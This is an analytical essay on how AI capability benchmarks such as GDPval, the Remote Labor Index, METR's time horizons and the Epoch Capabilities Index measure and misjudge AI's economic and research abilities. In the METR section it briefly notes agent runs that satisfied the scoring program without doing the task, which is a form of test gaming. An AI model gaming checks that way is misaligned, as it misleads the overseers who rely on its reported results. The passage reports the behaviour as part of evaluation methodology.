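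Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. The 1,320 tasks take an expert about seven hours each on average. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's own finished version. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, and the headline scores come from these.

In one task, the model plays an account manager at a company that makes medical equipment. It gets a spreadsheet of prices and a prospective client's request for a quote, and has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web. It then has to work out what to offer, price it and set out the quote in an Excel file.

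A grader from the same occupation compares the model's file with the professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Style sometimes revealed which file was the model's (Grok's output occasionally included its own name). Two experts who judged the same work agreed only 71% of the time.

At launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Since Anthropic is a competitor, OpenAI doesn't seem to have designed the test to favor its own models. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Mercor, which builds its own tests of professional work, lists a top score of 79.9% on the public tasks in *The GDPval leaderboard*, though a change of graders could easily account for the difference of about six points.

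Some early gains were easy. GPT-5 left black squares in over half of its PDFs. Prompting it to check its files before submitting them removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 points.

Work that lost a comparison could still be usable. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The most common rating was that the work was acceptable but the human's was better. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so by this measure only about 18% of all its work was unfit for use.

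Artificial Analysis ran its own version, GDPval-AA, in which a language model compared AI systems' work with that of other AI systems instead of a person's. On 27 October 2026 it removed GDPval-AA from its Intelligence Index without giving a reason, though it still reports the results separately. Burnham had described GDPval as close to saturated months earlier, but saturation may not fully explain the removal, because comparisons between models have no fixed ceiling. The new index also relies more on private tasks, and GDPval-AA used the public ones.

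### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

OpenAI had professionals write tasks for GDPval. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. Their 240 projects include animations, architectural drawings, music, games and data dashboards. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, but a few large projects raise these averages. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

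One client wanted to advertise a new design of earbuds. The brief includes images of the earbuds from the back, front and top, and of the replaceable battery and charging case. The client asked for five short animations and for 3D models of the earbuds and case. The animations have to show features such as the silicone tips and how the stem swaps out for a fresh battery. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on the project.

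The client wants the same earbuds to appear in all five clips and match the pictures provided, and also wants the 3D files. A video generator can make an attractive clip of an earbud, but that would not be enough for this project. GPT-5 attempted it and failed.

Three people compare each AI attempt with the freelancer's work. They decide by majority whether the attempt meets the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

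The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, completed six projects (2.5%) to a passing standard. Clients had paid $1,720 for those six, about 1.2% of the value of the whole set. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of the six systems, with 0.8%. Many of the failures fell far short of passing. Some agents handed in corrupted files, and others made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The judges needed only 11 minutes on average and agreed with each other 94% of the time.

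The set-up made the task harder than necessary. One of the scaffolds normally stopped after an hour, and its Linux computers couldn't run standard design programs such as Photoshop. Later tests gave the models up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications (still without Photoshop) and a second agent to criticise the first agent's work.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The previous record was 4.2%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in a different scaffold, so some of the rise probably came from the better scaffold. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is clearer evidence of a better model, because both ran in the same scaffold. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, mainly because Fable 5 costs more to run. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable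 5.2 came out later and may well score much higher.

The builders tried to automate grading so they could keep up with new models. They built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders had passed 6.3%.

For a bathroom design project, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted a 3D model of the new bathroom and a realistic picture that was supposed to show the model. But GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and the model was misshapen and had no surface detail. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this, and AI systems are still bad at using 3D software.

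### Why the scores were so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Origin | Tasks that professionals wrote for the test | Freelancers' past projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | One document or spreadsheet | Video, 3D models, drawings, audio |
| Judges' question | Which is better, or is it a tie? | Is it as good, and would a client accept it? |
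| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The evidence is mixed on whether the longer projects explain the difference. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as the tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, their success rate was no lower on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could write down quickly.

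The type of output probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which language models are good at. Mazeika and colleagues left out Upwork's writing categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects and they would have added little information. Including them would have raised the launch score above 2.5%. The two tests therefore cover very different kinds of computer work, and neither score is a fair estimate of AI's ability across all of it.

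A third benchmark supports this explanation. APEX-Agents has tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, and the model must find relevant information among irrelevant files and half-finished projects. About 90% of the answers are plain text. The best overall score was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 86.9% on the investment-banking tasks. All the tasks are public, so preparation may have helped, but the irrelevant files and unfinished projects clearly didn't keep scores low for long.

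The judges' standards don't explain much of the gap between scores on the two tests. On both, the model has to do about as well as a paid professional, and on GDPval usable work can still lose to the professional's.

The difference in speed is also smaller than it looks. Between launch and February 2026, the best score rose by 26 points on GDPval and by less than 2 points on the Remote Labor Index. But near zero, on the flat part of the S-curve, a gain in ability raises the score only slightly. If both curves are equally steep, the gain in ability on GDPval was only about twice the gain on the Remote Labor Index. This comparison is rough because the Remote Labor Index's rise was from six projects to ten. In that test's launch results, newer models generally came closer to what the client wanted even when they failed, which is another sign of progress that the score missed.

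### What builders leave out of a job

Turning a job into a benchmark means leaving out the parts that don't fit. GDPval leaves out physical work, so a high score on its nursing tasks doesn't show whether a model could look after a patient. It also excludes work that depends on personal data, a company's own software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten know-how. The Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork and projects that require talking to the client.

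The remaining tasks are self-contained, so the request and files include nearly everything the model needs, apart from what it can look up on the web. This makes the tasks easier than the actual job. A client who asks for a quote on medical equipment may not be sure what she needs, and a good account manager finds out before looking up prices. In GDPval, someone has already worked out what the client needs and included it in the task.

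To test how much this help matters, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. Freelance projects lose less when they are turned into test tasks, since a freelancer normally starts with a short brief and little knowledge of the client's business.

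The need to grade work quickly also rules out some tasks. Mazeika and colleagues dropped search-engine optimisation, which tries to move a website up the search results, because its effects take time to appear. A judge can tell in a few minutes that an advert is too short, but not whether it will sell earbuds. A professional's judgement is often most valuable in work with delayed results.

Suppose an account manager spends a quarter of her week on work that could be turned into GDPval tasks. A model that can do 80% of those tasks can do 20% of her week's work. Its score is not evidence of whether it can do the other three-quarters.

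Nobody has measured that share for every occupation, but *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* estimates that GDPval covers 47.8% of work activities and 58.5% of skills, the best combined coverage of the agent benchmarks it compares. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher suggests starting from the job rather than from a benchmark. He picked tasks from his own work and checked whether agents could do them.

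### Ten linked tasks

A model that does individual tasks well may still fail to complete a whole job. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, each using the result of the one before. If the model does each task correctly 90% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, the chance that the whole job is right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. To get nine jobs in ten right, the model would need to do each task correctly about 99% of the time.

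Signal65, an analyst firm, gives a similar example from IT work. The success rate drops from 98.6% for a single job to about 90% for a workflow with five steps. A 98.6% success rate at each of the five steps would give 93%, and the rest of the loss comes from steps that require the model to retrieve information.

The 35% assumes that mistakes are spread evenly and independently. A model that gets all ten tasks right in nine jobs and all ten wrong in a tenth job also succeeds on 90% of tasks, but it finishes 90% of the jobs. Real mistakes probably fall between these two patterns. A GDPval score can't be used directly as the task success rate in this calculation, because a document that loses to an expert's may still be good enough for the next step.

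Human checking changes the result much more. If a person reviews each task before the next one starts, and finds and fixes every mistake, the job always succeeds. If she finds and fixes only eight mistakes in ten, each task is right 98% of the time and the job succeeds 82% of the time. The calculation doesn't apply when people can spot a mistake early and know how to fix it, but it still applies to mistakes that nobody notices until the end of the project, like the picture of the bathroom.

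Checking also has to take less time than it saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a GDPval task takes an expert 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review. If the expert tries the model once and does the task herself whenever the result isn't good enough, the expected time is:

time = model's time + 109 + (1 − success rate) × 404

The model takes only a few minutes, so the method saves time if the success rate is above about 27%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have made the expert slower than working alone, while GPT-5, at 39%, would have made her about 1.12 times as fast. These estimates count every document judged worse than the human's as a failure, which understates the model's usefulness, but they leave out the harm from a disastrous mistake that the reviewer misses.

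With the same figures, an expert working alone would need about 67 hours for the ten-task job. With a model that succeeds 90% of the time, she would need about 25 hours, spending 18 on reviews and 7 on redoing the one task the model gets wrong.

### Changed jobs, so far

Patwardhan and colleagues wanted an early sign of AI's economic effects, because statistics on growth and adoption can take years to show the effects of a new technology. Mazeika and colleagues wanted a standard measure of how much remote work AI can automate. Both aims require drawing conclusions about the wider economy from finished tasks, and the scores alone can't justify those conclusions.

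Brand and Burnham expect high scores to accompany changes in how people work, rather than the automation of whole professions. Their model is coding agents, to which programmers now hand over many self-contained tasks. Programmers spend more of their time planning and checking, much like the expert in the example, but they still have jobs. Adamczewski went further on Epoch AI's podcast and said GDPval had failed as a leading indicator because productivity statistics hadn't followed its scores. Burnham blamed "a pun in the name" for raising expectations that the tasks didn't support.

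The employment figures mostly fit this reading. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), which uses American payroll data, finds only modest differences overall between occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of employment in the sample, employment trends differ noticeably between the most and least exposed occupations. If companies hand self-contained tasks to AI first, junior staff could well be affected before anyone else, but the figures don't prove that this is the cause.

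Upwork is a closer test, since it is the source of most of the Remote Labor Index. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang's study of 49,610 freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' prices also came to predict who got hired better than before, while their education, experience and ratings predicted it less well.

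This happened while the best automation rate was still below 5%, so a low rate on the Remote Labor Index didn't mean that freelancers were safe from AI. The index leaves out the writing categories, and a client can use a chatbot for part of a project without automating all of it.

AI can also create work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, reports larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding, but some clients plausibly respond to cheaper work by ordering more of it. An automation rate can't measure any such increase, because it is calculated from a fixed list of projects that clients wanted before these tools existed.

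## METR's time horizon, and what agents finish in real research work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index report the share of tasks that a model does well enough. METR, which also ran the study of maintainers' merge decisions, instead estimates an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that the agent completes half the time. It measures a task's length by the working hours a skilled person needs to do it.

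A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Hours have no upper limit, so METR can put systems from 2019 and 2026 on one chart. Many forecasts that AI will soon do months of work on its own extend the trend line on that chart. How far to trust them depends partly on how the horizon compares with what agents finish for people who need the work done.

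### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

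An agent attempts each task six times. METR looks for runs that satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, and corrects their scores. Then it fits the S-curve from the first chapter, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 × (log2 h − log2 t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the 50% horizon. The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, and 0.6 is an illustrative value for how steeply success falls with each one. If *h* is 4 hours, the curve gives:

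| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

At the 80% horizon, 0.6 × (log2 h − log2 t) equals ln(0.8/0.2), which is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than 4 hours. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of 4 hours, or 48 minutes.

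Real curves have a similar slope. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. With the slope in the example, the 99% horizon would be just over a minute. METR doesn't report that figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

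METR also doesn't count a collection of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The doubling time depends on the tasks

METR's first paper on the subject, in March 2025, found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend:

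| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The top row barely moves partly because METR kept the old estimates for the oldest models.)

The revision in the bottom row, from a doubling time of 109 days to 89, raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to about seventeenfold. The new tasks made the line steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raising those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A doubling time therefore depends on the set of tasks used to measure it, and *METR Time Horizons* includes the same caution with its own estimate of about 3.5 months for recent doublings.

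The new collection soon ran short of hard tasks. It had 31 that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her median forecast in January was 24 hours for the best horizon by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 reached half of that in February.

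*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains why the interval was so wide. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, and 94% of those that take between 16 minutes and about an hour. These shorter tasks hardly affect where the curve crosses 50%, so the estimate depends on the few long ones. The essay also suggests that METR's plain scaffold may have held the models back, but METR had already tried Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and found no significant difference.

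In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to a reply to the essay, timing people on the existing tasks is several researcher-years of work. METR and Epoch AI built a set of longer tasks, MirrorCode, in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a task Epoch AI believes would take an engineer weeks. A METR researcher says models seem to have partly saturated MirrorCode while its builders were still working on it.

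METR published a larger update in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks far longer than the old ones and some that call for judgement, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

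### If the human times are wrong

If METR's contractors all took twice as long as a typical professional, a two-hour task would be recorded as four hours, and every model's horizon would be double what it should be. But the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this on METR's data. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis did not test whether stronger people did the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the true growth would be faster than METR's trend line.

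The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

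GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes on the new tasks, so part of the rapid growth since 2023 came from crossing this easy stretch. That doesn't explain the later growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is a doubling about every 113 days, though the figure is rough because it comes from only two models, both with wide error margins.

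The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves, at least for tasks like METR's. METR also says that its horizons don't transfer to ordinary jobs. Its contractors start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire, and need longer than someone who knows it. In METR's 2025 paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve issues as the code's regular maintainers did. METR's tasks, like GDPval's, are also more self-contained than most work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, finds this problem in benchmarks generally.

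### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has data on messier tasks, because its researchers use coding agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures success with an AI classifier that searches the agents' sessions for evidence of how each task turned out. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain.

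No one timed people doing these tasks, so the human times are less certain than METR's measured ones. Leaving out the uncertain cases could bias the success rate in either direction, because a researcher may say nothing after giving up on an agent or after getting exactly what she wanted.

In a second report under the same main title, published in November, OpenAI found that agents finished 46% of delegated tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

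An agent's success rate under human supervision is weak evidence of what it would finish alone. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the same report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. The two statements are compatible because the system is described as working under human direction.

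The difference from METR's results is large. An agent that finishes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks probably has a 50% horizon of around two hours, and a working week is about 20 times that. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

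That gap is in the level of ability. To estimate the rate of growth, we can convert OpenAI's two percentages with the formula above. The rise from 23% to 46% is 1.05 units on the ability scale, or about 1.7 doublings of the horizon at a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Over the seven or eight months since March, that is a doubling every four to five months, only a little slower than METR's 3.6 months. If success in real work falls more gradually as tasks get longer, the same rise means even faster growth. Two percentages from one company are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that progress on real research tasks has stalled while benchmark results improve quickly.

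### Is the benchmark 33 times too generous?

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks the growth rates have also diverged. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence at 80% success. For the benchmark evidence, Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. These horizons are about 33 times as long as the one he finds for the same models in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

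He also gives a larger ratio. His conversion yields 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so OpenAI's 80% horizon must be about 12 minutes. The ratio of 33 is fairer because it at least compares figures for the same model.

Naam blames the gap on benchmark builders' preference for tasks that are easy to score. He adds that the 80% time horizon of OpenAI's models grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.

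**Impossible tasks.** One reply is that some of the tasks people give to agents can't be done at all. The file may not exist, the agent may lack permission, or the idea may simply be wrong. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its collection, but nobody does this for a researcher's requests. A small share of them has an enormous effect at the 80% level. Here is the earlier example, with a horizon of 4 hours on the tasks that are possible:

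| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours 5 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 15% | 2 hours 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 2 hours 13 minutes | none |

If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 80%, and the 80% horizon disappears. OpenAI's 12-minute figure could come from an agent that is unreliable on short tasks, or from a more reliable one that receives a fair number of impossible requests. The 50% horizon changes much less when some tasks are impossible, so it is safer to use for comparisons.

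A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain slow growth, though, because the 80% horizon would remain the same fraction of the underlying horizon, and both would take the same time to double.

**Harder requests.** Another reply, which does address growth, is that people give a better assistant harder work. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect. Tidying up a plotting script and finding out why a training run went wrong might both take three hours, but they aren't equally hard for an agent. If researchers have moved from tasks like the first to tasks like the second, the success rate on three-hour tasks will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. METR gives every model the same tasks, so its trend doesn't have this problem.

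The two sides of Naam's ratio also measure human time differently. METR's figures are for a contractor who has never seen the code, while OpenAI's estimates may well be for one of its own researchers, who knows it. If so, METR's factor of 5 to 18 between them applies, and a task that takes the researcher 12 minutes would take the contractor one to three and a half hours. The ratio of 33 would then shrink to between 2 and 7. Naam's benchmark figures are also conversions from an index rather than horizons that METR measured, which adds another source of error.

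In an addendum, Naam discusses the choice of index, the impossible tasks, and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies he has data for. He can't check the last possibility because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, and he criticises the company for this.

His comparison convincingly shows that someone who reads METR's chart and expects to hand an agent a full day's work and get it back finished will usually be disappointed. The exact factor of 33 is much less certain. The claim of slow growth is also much less certain, because it depends on four months of data and on a mix of tasks that was changing at the time.

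### Developers with and without AI

Success rates alone don't show whether people get more done with AI. METR tested this in a 2025 trial in which experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI, and they worked more slowly when they could.

AI slowed the developers down by 19%, a figure that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* repeats. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

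On METR's chart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about an hour. This seemed to conflict with the result of METR's trial because the two measured different things. The chart compares an agent with someone new to the code, on tasks with automatic checks. The trial compared the same developer with and without AI, on a project the developer had worked on for years, and the result had to meet the project's own standards. The developer needed little help, and checking the AI's work took time.

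METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools but considers the results hard to interpret (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026). Some developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI, so those tasks were left out of the trial. If AI helps most on those tasks, the trial underestimates its value. Developers had also started running several agents at once, which made it unclear how much time each task took.

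The 19% slowdown is therefore good evidence about early 2025, but not about today. It is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports, because skilled people got even the direction of the effect wrong.

### A twofold acceleration, mostly behind black bars

The most direct study of AI's effect on research took place inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed staff, and Anthropic showed it internal data on training and computing, benchmark scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

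Its main conclusion is that capabilities at Anthropic have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the speed-up is 1.9-fold. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, though Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit that explanation. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

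METR thinks AI's own work on research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its broadest conclusions freely. It disclosed that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause. METR has previously criticised Anthropic's reasoning about the survey of 16 employees, which is some reason to trust its judgement here, though not a substitute for the data.

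If AI really did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. (She hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the hidden parts.)

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If only the methods speed up, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
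2. Better methods need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, progress grows with the square root of the researchers' work. A factor of 2 to 3 then takes 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. The easy ideas run out sooner at a faster pace, so by now the factor may have to be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold uplift, which matches the calculation surprisingly well. But the developers in METR's trial also reported an uplift, even though they were working more slowly. The researchers' uplift could also be quite modest if the true acceleration is 1.3 rather than 2 and AI caused only part of it.

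OpenAI's data make a tenfold uplift look high, at least for that company. In the calculation used for GDPval, a researcher gives an agent tasks that would take her three hours each, checks each result for half an hour and redoes the 54% that fail. She spends about 2.1 hours per task, which makes her 1.4 times as fast as she would be without the agent. She can do better by running several agents at once or by correcting a failed attempt instead of starting again, and OpenAI's researchers do both. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. People still had to choose the projects and judge the results, and OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more and more of their time.

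METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns growth, but METR's own time-horizon chart doesn't clearly show the same acceleration. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is nearly identical to the 109 days METR had found on its original tasks for models released since 2024, and slower than the 89 days on the revised tasks. The chart covers public models and the November tasks are new, so it could easily miss an acceleration in Anthropic's unreleased models. The public evidence so far supports very fast growth in the length of checkable tasks that agents can finish, but most of the evidence that this growth has recently doubled in speed is in the part of the report that Anthropic redacted.

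## The Epoch Capabilities Index: do all the scores reflect one ability?

Naam's horizons and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration both relied on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The original is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compares to an IQ test. A single number is a fair summary if models that do better on one benchmark also do better on the others. They generally do, but it is much harder to explain why.

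### Putting every test on one scale

The index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, since few models have scores on both the oldest and the newest benchmarks. The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then uses the S-curve to predict the scores. A program adjusts all these numbers together until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores.

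For example, suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 50% on A and 12% on B. The 50% means that the model's capability equals A's difficulty. For B, ln(0.12/0.88) is about −2, so the model's capability is about 2 units below B's difficulty, which makes B about 2 units harder than A. If a newer model scores 50% on B and has never taken A, its capability is about 2 units above the first model's, and the formula predicts a score of about 88% on A. The real data contain hundreds of such links that aren't perfectly consistent, so the program finds the values that fit them best overall.

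This leaves the zero point and the size of a unit undecided. Ho and colleagues fix both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models. The errors form a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better.

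The result also depends on which benchmarks are in the collection. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice without adding new information about the models.

### How much one factor explains

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explains the scores. AI benchmarks show the same pattern. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank in other categories nearly as well as in the same category.

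Researchers often summarise such data with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to base models from 21 families. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applies it to base and chat models separately. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, Epoch AI) applies it to the data behind the index.

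| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 base models | 12 | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 70.8% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Released since 2023 | about 50% |

These shares sound like a discovery about the inside of the models, but they mostly restate the correlations. If *k* tests all correlate with each other by the same amount *r*, the first component's share is:

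share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For 12 unrelated tests, the formula gives 8%. Ren and colleagues' 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.675 among chat models. For that correlation, the formula gives 70%, almost exactly the share they found.

The correlations depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. In a class of nine-year-olds, the correlation nearly disappears. A model from 2019 will score lower than a model from 2025 on almost any test, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose models have a wide range of release dates show higher correlations for this reason. Computing power has a similar effect. Within each family of models, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computation used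 in training. Burnham's lower figure of 50% may partly reflect a narrower range of models and more varied tests, which included video questions and office work.

Burnham's second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tests in which an agent operates a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the lowest was GPT-5, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". He thinks Anthropic gave its models this profile on purpose, by concentrating on coding agents.

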